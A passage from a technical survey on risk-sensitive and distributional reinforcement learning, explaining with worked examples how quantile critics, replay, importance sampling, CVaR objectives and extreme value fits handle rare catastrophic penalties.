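Unlike these models, a reinforcement learning critic trains on bootstrapped targets and keeps receiving new data, and an isolated penalty violates the theorem's assumption of a smooth density. The percentages therefore do not apply to the critic, but they are a reason to suspect that a large critic's lower quantiles are too high.

*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos et al., 2024) cites this bias to explain errors in agents that hedge a bank's options portfolio over 30 days. These agents need value at risk and CVaR at confidence levels of 95% or 99%, where estimates of both are volatile. Adding quantiles could help in theory, but according to the paper it also adds parameters and increases the risk of overfitting.

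### Reducing the noise in the estimated mean

Kuang and colleagues separate the error in a critic's predicted mean into three parts. The first comes from representing a distribution with N atoms. The second comes from the critic not matching its own targets exactly, and the third comes from computing those targets from a replay memory rather than the true transition probabilities. The representation error shrinks as N grows, with a bound proportional to 1/N. Adding atoms does not remove the other two errors, because the critic trains on batches of limited data.

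In simulations, noise in the quantile estimates was uneven across quantile levels. In a chain of six states with a two-peaked reward at the end, a quantile critic fitted the peaks well after 10,000 steps. It fitted the tails and the sparse region between the peaks poorly, and its quantiles were more often in the wrong order there. In a second example, two actions had exponentially distributed returns with means of 1.2 and 1. The critic underestimated the better action, overestimated the worse one and chose the worse one.

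Their remedy changes how the agent calculates the mean. Instead of averaging the atoms equally, it fits them with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which expresses a quantile through the moments of the distribution:

q(τ) = μ + σ[z + (z² − 1)S/6 + (z³ − 3z)K/24 + …].

Here μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, S the skewness, K the kurtosis, and z the quantile of a standard normal distribution at the same level. A weighted regression of the atoms on these terms gives μ as its intercept. The method gives less weight to atoms at levels up to 0.1 and from 0.9 upwards by assigning them an error variance v greater than 1. The designer has to choose v by trial and error, since the true error variances are unknown.

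In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the new estimate converged to the correct mean on average, while the plain average of 128 atoms did not. The learned distribution was also closer to the one obtained from 1,000 simulated episodes. In six simulated robot tasks, the method improved on DSAC and produced more stable learning curves.

None of these tests involved a rare catastrophe, for which reducing the weight of the tail can be dangerous. Fitting only a mean and a standard deviation to the correct 200 atoms for the risky action gives an estimated mean of 5 when the weights are equal. At v = 6 the estimate is 9, the same as for the safe action, and for any larger v the agent takes the risk. The published version also fits skewness and kurtosis, and its estimate at v = 6 is about 3.3, so the agent stays with the safe action. The agent's choice thus depends on the regression terms and the weights,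 which add no information about the penalty. The proof that the method reduces variance assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but the errors for an isolated penalty are either zero or 1,000 units.

The same problem is more extreme when rewards are heavy-tailed. In *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020) point out that a sample average is an inefficient estimate of the mean when outliers are common, and they replace it with a maximum-likelihood estimate. When rewards followed a heavy-tailed t-distribution, their agent met the paper's criterion for robust convergence in 80% of cases, compared with 1% for both the standard rule for means and an ordinary distributional learner.

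The estimator achieves this by giving outliers almost no influence. This is harmless under a t-distribution, where very good and very bad outcomes balance each other. The catastrophes considered here have no matching good outcomes, so an estimator that left out the penalty would put the mean of the risky action at 10 instead of 5.

### What the efficiency theory guarantees

In their work on statistical efficiency, Cheng and colleagues find that quantile critics nevertheless use their data well. They consider a fixed policy and a finite number of states and actions. Their estimator uses n samples of the reward and next state for each state-action pair to build an empirical model of the environment. It then repeats the distributional Bellman update and the quantile projection, which replaces each distribution with N quantiles, until the quantiles stop changing.

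With N atoms and n samples, the error in every atom of every state is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(N/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The error is measured against the atoms that the same procedure would produce from the true model. Halving this error bound takes four times as many samples, and a critic with 200 atoms needs about four times as many samples as one with 50 to get the same bound.

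The atoms are also statistically efficient, meaning that for a fixed N, no other regular estimator has a lower variance in the limit of many samples. A regular estimator is one whose large-sample behaviour is stable under small changes to the data distribution. The atoms remain efficient as N grows, so in that limit the quantile representation wastes no information. The difficulty of estimating the tail therefore comes from a lack of data rather than from the use of quantiles. Better estimates require more observed penalties or additional assumptions about the shape of the tail, such as those of extreme value theory, which can lower the variance if they are correct.

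The theory's implications for rare penalties are limited because it assumes equal sampling of every state and action, which requires a simulator that the researcher can query at will. If an agent learning from its own experience takes the risky action on 1% of a million steps, it gets only 10,000 samples of that action, with about 50 expected penalties.

An isolated penalty violates the theorem's assumption of a positive reward density, as it does for the finite-sample bounds for the learning rule. If a few rewards fill the gap between the penalty and ordinary rewards, the theorem may apply, but its error bound contains the inverse of the lowest return density over a wide central range of levels. A density of 0.001 there, instead of 1, can increase the bound a thousandfold and the number of samples needed to guarantee a given error a millionfold. The real error may be much smaller than this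 upper bound, but the theory does not guarantee it.

The third condition concerns confidence intervals. Cheng and colleagues show that the error in smooth summaries of the distribution, such as the mean, becomes approximately normal as the sample size n grows. Their bound on the remaining departure from normality is proportional to N^(13/4)/n^(1/4), where N is the number of atoms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 200 atoms falls below 1, where it starts to be informative, only when n exceeds 200¹³, or about 8 × 10²⁹. The slow rate in n comes from the abrupt steps in the quantile projection. At realistic sample sizes, an agent that has observed few penalties has no proven basis for a normal confidence interval.

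### Replaying recorded penalties

An agent that cannot collect more penalties can still train more often on those it has. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard arrangement in DQN. A memory holds the last million transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Every fourth step, the agent draws 32 transitions uniformly at random and trains on them, so it replays each transition eight times on average before the memory discards it.

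If every stored transition were a visit to the risky action, about 15% of these minibatches would contain a penalty. If only one transition in 100 were such a visit, the memory would hold about 50 penalties, and about one minibatch in 625 would contain one. With the batches of 128 that Somavaji NS and colleagues used, this would rise to about one in 157. If penalties were rarer still, with one risky visit per 1,000 steps and a penalty rate of 0.0005, a memory of a million transitions would contain no penalty 61% of the time.

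The Atari agents in these experiments also clipped rewards and prediction errors to between −1 and 1 for stability, so a penalty of 1,000 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1.

Prioritised replay selects informative transitions more often. Each transition has a priority, usually the size of the critic's last prediction error on it plus a small constant. The probability of drawing transition i is its priority raised to a power α, divided by the sum of all priorities in memory, each raised to the same power. (This α is unrelated to the α in CVaR.) At α = 0, the draws are uniform, and higher values concentrate them on transitions with large errors.

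Schaul and colleagues first tested prioritised replay on Blind Cliffwalk. The agent has to choose the right action in each of a series of states, and one wrong choice ends the episode. The only reward comes at the end, so with n states a random agent succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts. The memory then holds a single success among many failures. Prioritised replay learned the correct values with far fewer updates than uniform replay, and the gap widened to several orders of magnitude in larger memories. On Atari, DQN with prioritised replay beat DQN with uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

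Blind Cliffwalk resembles the rare-penalty problem because one stored event matters more than thousands of others. But its reward is certain once the agent makes the right choices, so the prediction error disappears as the critic learns. A random penalty keeps producing large errors. A critic that correctly predicts a mean of 5 is still wrong by 995 on each penalty and by 5 on each ordinary return. Schaul and colleagues warn that the prediction error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

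Unequal replay also changes the apparent frequency of events. If a critic learns only the mean, with unclipped errors and α = 0.6 (the value that Schaul and colleagues chose for this form of priority), its upward and downward steps balance when penalties make up 3.5% of the replayed transitions for the risky action, seven times their true share. The critic then predicts a mean of about −25 instead of 5. With the same replay shares, a quantile critic would place its lowest seven atoms at −990 instead of only the lowest one. The agent would correctly avoid this risky action, but it would also reject actions whose penalties were rare enough to be worth the risk.

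Importance weights correct the bias. If P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i from a memory of M transitions, the agent multiplies the update by

(1 / (M × P(i)))^β.

The correction is complete at β = 1, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) also notes. An event replayed twenty times too often then counts for a twentieth as much each time. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, because they thought a small bias matters little while the policy is still changing.

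Full correction also removes much of the gain in speed. The survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) attributes this to the weights that remove the bias, which slow learning from the transitions that prioritisation selects. In a quantile critic, penalties then push on the lowest atom as strongly on average, relative to ordinary returns, as they do under uniform replay. They do so in smaller, more frequent steps, which reduces the noise.

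### Simulating rare events

Where a simulator exists, researchers can make penalties more frequent and weight the returns to correct for the change. This technique, called importance sampling, uses weights like those in prioritised replay, but the simulator generates new penalties instead of repeating old ones. Suppose the simulator produces the penalty on half of all visits to the risky action instead of 0.5%. Each penalty then has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and each ordinary return has a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. The weighted estimate of the penalty rate is correct on average, and its variance is 199 times lower than with ordinary simulation.

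Importance sampling doesn't help in a one-step example, because computing the weights already requires the true penalty rate. It helps when the simulator's designer knows the probability of each step but not how likely a long sequence of steps is to end in disaster. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of reaching a disaster before any other end state as a value function with its own Bellman equation. It then changes the simulator's transition probabilities so that disasters occur often enough to estimate that probability.

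*FIRE* (2022) applies the technique while the policy is still improving. Its agent decides where to run and back up services in a computer network whose servers occasionally fail. During training, the simulator makes servers fail more often than they really do, and weights like those calculated above correct each Q-learning update for this.

A poor choice of simulated probabilities can make the estimate worse, because the weights multiply across the steps of a sequence. If each of 50 steps carried a 0.5% risk and the simulator raised it to 50%, a sequence without any penalty would have a weight of about 9 × 10¹⁴. In reality 78% of sequences contain no penalty, but this simulation would almost never produce one. Raising the risk to only 2% per step would keep that weight at about 2.1. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which studies rare delays in queues, cites results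 showing that weighting individual states instead of whole trajectories can greatly reduce the variance.

Adaptive methods adjust the simulated probabilities as they go, but *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that they may also begin with too few failures to learn from. Drawing some of the samples from the original probabilities is a safeguard because it bounds the variance.

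Importance weights correct for the difference between the altered simulator and the original, but not for errors in the original. If the original simulator gives the penalty a probability of 0.0005 when the true rate is 0.005, even a perfect estimate of the simulator's returns puts the risky action's mean at 9.5, and a risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action to the safe one.

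## Why policies enter states with rare penalties

Repeatedly taking the risky action can be optimal. If the penalty falls on one visit in 2,000, a risk-neutral agent with a perfect critic should take the risk. Over 10,000 visits, it will incur about five penalties and still collect about 95,000, compared with 90,000 from the safe action. A designer who finds five penalties unacceptable needs a different objective or a larger penalty, because improving the critic would not change the agent's choice.

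Mistakes begin when the critic scores the risky action too high. The table compares three agents that all take the risk. The safe action scores 9 under both objectives.

| Agent maximises | Penalty rate | True score of risky action | Predicted score | Taking the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Correct |
| Mean | 1 in 200 | 5 | 10 | A mistake |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 10 | A mistake |

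Whether a critic is good enough depends on the agent's objective. When a penalty occurs at a rate of one in 2,000 and the critic has missed it, a risk-neutral agent still makes the right choice, but a risk-averse agent takes a risk that it should refuse.

All three agents behave identically, so researchers cannot tell from the number of visits to risky states whether a critic is wrong. They have to compare the critic's predictions with the true penalty rate, which they know only if they built the environment themselves.

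### Choosing among many risky actions

Having more actions to choose from makes a mistake more likely. Suppose that an agent has ten actions, all with the same returns as the risky action at a penalty rate of 0.005, and has tried each one 200 times. Each action has about a 37% chance of having no recorded penalty. The chance that at least one of the ten has none is

1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 99%.

An agent that picks the highest estimate will pick one of these. The ten estimates are correct on average, at 5, but the highest of them averages about 9.95, so the agent will almost certainly prefer one of the ten to the safe action.

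The agent therefore needs more data on each action. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one penalty from each of the ten, it must try each one 1,053 times, compared with 598 times if there is only one risky action. After it has tried each 2,000 times, the chance that any of the ten looks better than the safe action is about 0.5%.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the actor moves towards any peak in the critic's predictions, including peaks that are errors. Moghimi and Ku (2025) warn in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, tend to exploit such errors. As a precaution, they train two critics and build the targets from the one with the lower score, a technique from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic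 policy. This helps where the critics differ, but both will miss the penalty if they have learned from the same penalty-free records.

Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for moving from an earlier state to the one with the ten actions, and γ = 0.9. The target for the earlier state uses the action that looks best, so the predicted return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the true mean is 5.5. The agent would therefore choose the dangerous state over another route with a certain return of 9.5.

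If the agent keeps learning, it eventually corrects the mistake. It revisits the action it favours, incurs a penalty after another 200 visits on average, and then moves on to the next action that has no recorded penalty. On average, 3.7 of the ten actions start with no recorded penalty, so the agent makes roughly 730 more visits and incurs three or four penalties before it settles on the safe action. In practice it takes longer, because a quantile critic's estimates change only slightly after each penalty. An offline agent can't correct the mistake this way, because it learns from a fixed set of recorded data.

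### Giving up after an early penalty

An early penalty can also make an agent avoid a risk worth taking. Suppose the penalty rate is one in 2,000, so the risky action is better on average. The agent starts with this action and always picks the action with the higher estimated mean. After one penalty in n visits, its estimate for the risky action is 10 − 1,000/n, which is below 9 if n is less than 1,000.

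The chance of a penalty in the first 999 visits is 39%. If one occurs, the agent switches to the safe action and gathers no more data on the risky one, so the low estimate never changes. Other agents give up later, after several penalties close together. In the long run, about half of all agents abandon the risky action, although it is the better one.

An agent can correct an overestimate of an action's value because it keeps choosing the action and observing the returns. If it underestimates the value, it avoids the action and doesn't collect the returns that could correct the error. Occasional random actions help, but slowly. If the agent tries the risky action on 1% of its visits to the state, it needs 100,000 visits to collect another 1,000 returns.

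### Why a stricter CVaR level may change nothing

Lowering α makes an agent consider a smaller and worse share of outcomes. But if the critic predicts 10 at every quantile level, the CVaR is 10 whether α is 5%, 1% or 0.1%. With 200 atoms, the CVaR depends only on the lowest atom once α is 0.5% or less, so lowering α further has no effect.

A stricter CVaR level can help when the critic has learned part of the tail. If the lowest atom has fallen from 10 to 5 on its way to −990, and the others are still at 10, the agent takes the risk under CVaR at 5%, which is 9.5, but refuses it under CVaR at 1%, which is 7.5. But the stricter level also gives more weight to the least accurate part of every other prediction.

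### Learning only from the worst trajectories

Policy-gradient methods that maximise CVaR without a critic update the policy only from the worst αN of N trajectories. As Luo and Delage describe the method, each of these trajectories has a weight proportional to

R − q̂,

where R is its return and q̂ is the estimated α-quantile of the returns in the batch.

In this example, 200 trajectories all take the risky action, one incurs the penalty, and q̂ is the αN-th worst return. At α = 5%, the ten worst returns are −990 and nine returns of 10, so q̂ is 10. The nine trajectories that return 10 therefore have zero weight, and the update depends entirely on the penalty. At α = 0.5%, only the penalty remains. Its return now equals q̂, so its weight is also zero, and the agent learns nothing from the penalty even though it is in the sample.

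In practice, batches are often smaller. Luo and Delage, for example, update the policy after every 20 trajectories. If a policy took the safe and the risky action equally often, about 95% of such batches would contain no penalty. At α = 5%, even the worst trajectory in these batches would be uneventful and have zero weight.

The agent doesn't learn from good trajectories either. Luo and Delage, following earlier work, call this problem blindness to success. For example, an agent that happens to find the exit of a maze learns nothing from that run unless it was among the worst in its batch.

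Because CVaR is an average of quantiles, their remedy combines the usual CVaR gradient with the gradient of a quantile whose level the agent draws at random between 0 and α. The objective is still CVaR, but a quantile critic now allows every step of every trajectory to contribute. For each trajectory, the method works as follows:

1. It draws a starting level and looks up the critic's quantile v at that level.
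2. After a reward r, it computes the return still needed to reach that quantile, (v − r)/γ.
3. In the next state, it continues with the lowest level whose quantile is at least this amount.
4. It credits each action according to whether the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state reached v.

In the simplest version, an action at level τ gets a credit of τ if its return reaches the predicted quantile and −(1 − τ) if it falls short, so a good run can improve the policy. But these credits are bounded, like the quantile critic's updates, so only the CVaR part of the gradient depends on the size of a penalty.

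Luo and Delage tested the method in three environments with ten training runs each. In a maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the exit gives 10. The shortest path crosses a square that adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 30 to the reward, so the longer path has the better CVaR at 10%. The ordinary CVaR gradient learned no reasonable policy, because the worst trajectories all had the same return and therefore received zero weight. Return capping, which lowers every return above a target quantile to that quantile and then maximises the mean, reached high returns but did not find the longer path in every run. The combined method quickly converged to the longer path.

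In the second environment, a lunar lander received extra noise for touching down on the right. Only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time. In the third, a pendulum-balancing task, the ordinary CVaR gradient did avoid the noisy region but learned slowly, while the combined method achieved both high returns and strong risk aversion.

These results concern frequent risks. About one visit in six to the noisy square of the maze gives a reward at least 30 lower than a normal step, so even a batch of 20 trajectories contains several bad outcomes. Errors in the quantile critic could also affect the method, and Luo and Delage leave open whether its quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

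### CVaR at each step and over a whole episode

Even with a perfect critic, an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR in each state can fail to maximise the CVaR of its whole return. Suppose an undiscounted episode begins with a 2.5% chance of losing 100. Whether or not it loses, the agent then faces the usual safe and risky actions. The designer wants to maximise the whole episode's CVaR at 5%.

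Episodes that begin with the loss make up half of the worst 5%. All of their outcomes count towards the CVaR, so after the loss the agent should maximise the mean. The other half consists of the worst 2.6% of episodes without the loss (2.5/97.5), so when the loss doesn't occur, the agent should apply CVaR at 2.6%. An agent that applies CVaR at 5% in both cases is too cautious after the loss and not cautious enough otherwise.

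| After the first step | Highest acceptable penalty rate for the whole episode | Highest rate accepted by the step-by-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Lost nothing | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The step-by-step agent is too cautious after a loss and not cautious enough otherwise. At a penalty rate of one in 25,000, it takes the risk if it hasn't lost anything yet, which lowers the CVaR of the whole episode by about 0.3.

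Moghimi and Ku call a risk measure static if it applies to the return of the whole episode, and iterative if the agent applies it at every step. They note that a static measure makes the agent more cautious after good luck, which may seem unintuitive but is consistent with an overall limit on bad outcomes. To act this way, the agent has to know how it has done so far, so their method adds the accumulated discounted reward and the current discount factor to the state.

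The method covers a family called spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles q(u):

SRM = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights φ(u) add up to 1 and never increase with u, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. CVaR has a weight of 1/α up to level α and zero beyond it. Another member of the family mixes CVaR with the mean, so good outcomes still carry some weight.

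Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent uses the critic's quantiles for the start of the episode to build a function h that scores total returns. In the second, the actor learns to maximise the mean of h. For CVaR,

h(z) = q + min(z − q, 0)/α,

where z is the total return and q is the α-quantile of the whole return. The score is constant above q and falls in a straight line below it. In the example, q is 9 or 10. After a loss of 100, every possible total is below q, so maximising the mean of h is the same as maximising the mean return. Moghimi and Ku prove that their updates never make the risk measure worse, provided that each stage finds its exact optimum.

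They compared TD3 and DSAC with and without a risk measure that mixes the mean and CVaR. The risk-averse version of TD3 applied this measure to the whole episode, and the risk-averse version of DSAC applied it at each step. The table shows the average CVaR over five training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. The CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes for the simulated HIV treatment and the worst 20% for the three simulated robots.

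| Task | TD3 | TD3, whole-episode measure | DSAC | DSAC, step-by-step measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 44.6 | 53.8 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Hopper | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

Much of the gap between the two risk-averse agents already exists between plain TD3 and plain DSAC, so it is fairer to compare each agent with its own plain version. The whole-episode measure raised TD3's CVaR in all four tasks, while the step-by-step measure raised DSAC's slightly in two and lowered it in the other two. In a separate trading task, Moghimi and Ku used TD3 with both kinds of measure, and the step-by-step version gave lower mean returns at higher levels of risk aversion.

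Even with the right objective, an agent needs accurate quantile estimates. When the agents learned from recorded data instead, adding the whole-episode measure to a TD3 variant lowered CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4 in Hopper and from 43.2 to 38.6 in HalfCheetah, but raised it from 69.8 to 81.9 in Walker2D. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noise in the low quantiles, which are estimated from fewer samples, can outweigh the measure's benefit. Penalties in these robot tasks fell on 10% of the steps in the penalised region, so rarer penalties would leave even fewer samples.

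### Predictions for untried actions

A neural network also predicts returns for states and actions the agent has never tried, by extending patterns in its data. Suppose a car has driven at speeds 1, 2 and 3, with average returns of 7, 8 and 9. A network that continues this trend predicts 10 at speed 4. If the car skids on one trip in 200 at that speed, and each skid lowers the return by 1,000, the true mean is 5. The slower trips contain no sign of this, so the actor shifts the policy towards the higher speed.

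Offline methods often keep the policy close to the recorded actions so that it doesn't follow the network predictions least supported by the data. Moghimi and Ku, for example, add a term to the actor's objective that discourages departures from the data. But staying close to the data can also rule out safer actions.

Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment is an example. Their policies learned from the trades of an agent that had been trained only for high returns and that traded shares, gold and cash. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, they compare these policies with a portfolio that gives each asset the same weight. In the test period, the equal-weight portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 3.6%, compared with 15.3% for the best of the learned risk-averse policies. Moghimi and Ku explain that the data contained no diversified portfolios like this one, so the policies could not be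 expected to find them.

### RACER: adding uncertainty to the critic

An agent that is still gathering data needs some way to recognise unfamiliar actions before it tries them. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) separately trains several critics of the same type as C51, rather than quantile critics, and averages the return distributions they predict. The critics learn to agree where they have data, and Stachowicz and Levine expect them to disagree elsewhere. The actor then maximises the CVaR of the averaged distribution.

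Suppose fast driving normally returns 10, a rollover returns 0, and slow driving always returns 7. Four of five critics predict no rollovers at high speed, and the fifth predicts a 10% chance of one. The averaged distribution has a 2% chance of a rollover and a mean of 9.8, so a risk-neutral agent drives fast. The averaged distribution's CVaR at 5% is 6, so a risk-averse agent slows down. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give 8, so that agent would drive fast. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the averaged distribution is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs, so disagreement in the tail can only make the agent more cautious.

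RACER also starts the car with a low speed limit and raises it only while this improves the predicted CVaR. It trains the critics to predict a wider spread of returns for actions beyond the current limits.

In a real-world test with a one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two failures during training, neither above 2 metres per second. A standard soft actor-critic (SAC) had four, two of them above that speed. RACER also finished with a faster lap, 5.2 seconds against 5.9. The failure counts are too small to establish a difference in failure rates, but the simulations provide more data. The table shows the average number of failures over five training runs of 250,000 steps, with the final speed in metres per second in brackets.

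| Version | Car on flat ground | Car on bumpy ground | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 (5.87) | 363 (4.23) | 152 (7.67) |
| RACER | 69 (6.81) | 100 (4.59) | 11 (9.61) |
| RACER without uncertainty from lack of data | 122 (6.10) | 165 (4.60) | 23 (9.49) |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 (6.92) | 152 (4.67) | 26 (9.35) |

Accounting for the lack of data clearly reduced failures for the cars, but without it RACER still kept at least three quarters of its improvement over SAC. In HalfCheetah, results varied too much between runs to tell the two versions apart. RACER was also faster than SAC in all three tasks. Stachowicz and Levine think that rare failures disturb the critic's estimates, so the critic predicts ordinary driving better when there are fewer failures.

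An agent that considered only the worst 10% of outcomes drove faster than a risk-neutral one and failed far less often. Making it more cautious, so that it considered only the worst 5% or less, sharply reduced its speed.

Before one simulated rollover, for example, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the failure. CVaR fell as soon as it did, while the mean prediction remained high. In another case, the car recovered by steering in the direction of the roll.

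Disagreement between critics can reveal unfamiliar actions, but it may not reveal unseen outcomes in familiar situations. If an agent has taken the risky action 200 times and received 10 every time, its critics have all learned from the same 200 returns and may well all predict 10. An agent given the size of the possible penalty could do better. If it initially treated all penalty rates as equally likely, then after 200 visits without a penalty it would estimate the rate at 1 in 202 and the mean return at about 5. RACER's simulated cars learned from dozens of rollovers, so the experiments do not show how RACER would handle a failure it had never experienced.

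### ORAC: exploring despite caution

Avoiding unfamiliar actions also prevents an agent from learning that some of them are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze where the agent receives costs separately from rewards. The mean of the highest 5% of costs must not exceed 5.

A short path to the goal carries a penalty of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. A long path always carries a penalty of 4. When the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path's average penalty is 4.7, which is within the limit, but the penalty is 20 in all of its worst 5% of outcomes. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path.

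An existing risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, found the long path in six of ten training runs at this guard probability, and in three of ten when the probability was 10%. It could get stuck and take neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the error. A risk-neutral agent took the short path every time.

Their own method, ORAC, extends WCSAC with a separate policy for gathering data. Like RACER, it trains several critics, but it uses their disagreement in the opposite way. Where the reward critics disagree, it uses a reward estimate above their average, and where the cost critics disagree, it uses a cost estimate below their average. It then shifts each exploratory action towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost, giving cost more weight when the optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit. In the experiments,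 the shift shrinks to zero by the end of training.

ORAC found the long path in all ten runs when the guard probability was 15% and in eight of ten when it was 10%. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07, respectively, for the differences from WCSAC.

The benefits were less clear in more complex tasks. In a navigation task with moving obstacles, the mean of the worst 25% of costs was limited to 10. Both methods exceeded the limit, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. ORAC earned slightly more reward (11.2 compared with 10.1), but both differences were small relative to the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building with occasional power cuts, ORAC earned a higher average reward than WCSAC (−1,299 compared with −1,418), and the worst 5% of costs were about the same.

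Optimism can correct an agent's excessive avoidance of the long path, but it can also lead the agent to try an action whose penalty it has not yet seen. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. In their maze, an agent on the short path meets a guard within about ten episodes on average, even at the lower probability. At a penalty rate of 0.005, the agent would discover the danger by incurring the penalty, which would take about 200 visits.

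## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

An agent that has recorded few penalties can still estimate extreme outcomes if it knows roughly what shape the tail of its returns has. In extreme value theory, the outcomes beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a single two-parameter family for many distributions, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The agent can estimate the two parameters from moderately bad outcomes, which are more common, and extrapolate to worse ones.

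### The theorem and its condition

Take a low threshold u and keep only the returns below it. The shortfall Y = u − Z is the distance of such a return from the threshold. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the mid-1970s, describes what happens to the distribution of Y as u moves down towards the lowest possible return. Under one condition, it approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

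P(Y ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and 1 − exp(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions shrinks to zero. The condition, which Davar and colleagues state as membership of a maximum domain of attraction, concerns the worst of n independent returns. It requires that this worst return can be shifted and rescaled for each n so that its distribution converges, as n grows, to one that is not concentrated at a single point.

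The scale σ sets the size of typical shortfalls and may change with the threshold. The shape ξ determines how quickly extreme shortfalls become rare. If ξ is negative, no shortfall can exceed −σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. The Pareto tail with k = 2 from the earlier comparison of standard errors has ξ = 0.5. The table shows the effect of the shape when σ = 100.

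| Shape ξ | Mean shortfall | Shortfall exceeded 1% of the time | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67 | 180 | 200 |
| 0 | 100 | 461 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1,800 | No limit |

There are two common ways to estimate the parameters. Maximum likelihood searches for the values that make the recorded shortfalls most probable. The method of moments matches the mean m and variance v of the shortfalls, which gives

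ξ = (1 − m²/v)/2 and σ = m(1 + m²/v)/2.

This formula can never return a shape of 0.5 or more, so it understates very heavy tails.

The fitted GPD then gives the CVaR at levels more extreme than the threshold. If a share w of returns lies below u, and α is smaller than w, then for ξ ≠ 0 and ξ < 1

CVaR(α) ≈ u − (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + ((w/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

The CVaR is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With w = 5%, α = 0.1% and σ = 100, the CVaR lies about 1,740 below the threshold if ξ = 0.4 and about 2,630 below it if ξ = 0.5. A difference of 0.1 in ξ is about one standard error for a maximum-likelihood fit to 200 shortfalls.

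### POTPG: fitting simulated losses

Davar and colleagues apply the theorem to the total losses of whole episodes. Their algorithm, POTPG (peaks-over-threshold policy gradient), has no critic. Each iteration has four steps:

1. It simulates n episodes with the current policy.
2. It tries 20 thresholds, which leave between 21% and 2% of the episodes in the tail. A goodness-of-fit test rejects those for which the GPD fits badly, and the algorithm picks the least extreme threshold from which the fits remain acceptable.
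3. It fits the GPD and calculates the CVaR.
4. It changes each policy parameter slightly, simulates again with the same random seed and threshold, and uses the difference in CVaR as the gradient.

A threshold close to ordinary outcomes supplies plenty of data, but the tail beyond it may not resemble a GPD, which biases the estimate. A more extreme threshold reduces this bias but leaves few shortfalls, so the fit is noisy. If no threshold passes the test, POTPG uses the average of the worst recorded losses, which is also the baseline method in the experiments.

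In the first experiment the losses followed an exact GPD, so the assumed form was correct at every threshold. The policy had one parameter, and the objective was the CVaR of the worst 0.2% of outcomes. With 2,000 episodes per estimate, the ordinary average used four losses, while POTPG used about 40 even at its most extreme threshold. Over 50 runs for each of three shape parameters (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), POTPG approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier.

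The second experiment was closer to practice. A bank has sold a 26-week option on a stock and adjusts its hedge every week. Hedging with other options is expensive, so the bank has to choose what fraction of the option's gamma to neutralise. Gamma measures how fast the required stock holding changes with the stock's price. The objective was to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.1% of hedging losses. Davar and colleagues simulated a million paths for each of several fractions, and from these estimated the best fraction to be 0.599, with a CVaR of 40.4.

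With 1,000 episodes per estimate, the worst 0.1% is a single episode. Over 100 runs, POTPG had clearly lower errors than the ordinary average, and its lead was larger than with 10,000 episodes, but neither method found the best share. With 1,000 episodes, the typical error in the estimated CVaR stayed between roughly 17 and 21 for both methods, about half the true value. With 10,000 episodes, it was roughly 7 to 9. Since each iteration simulates every episode twice, a run with 10,000 episodes per estimate used about 3 million episodes in total.

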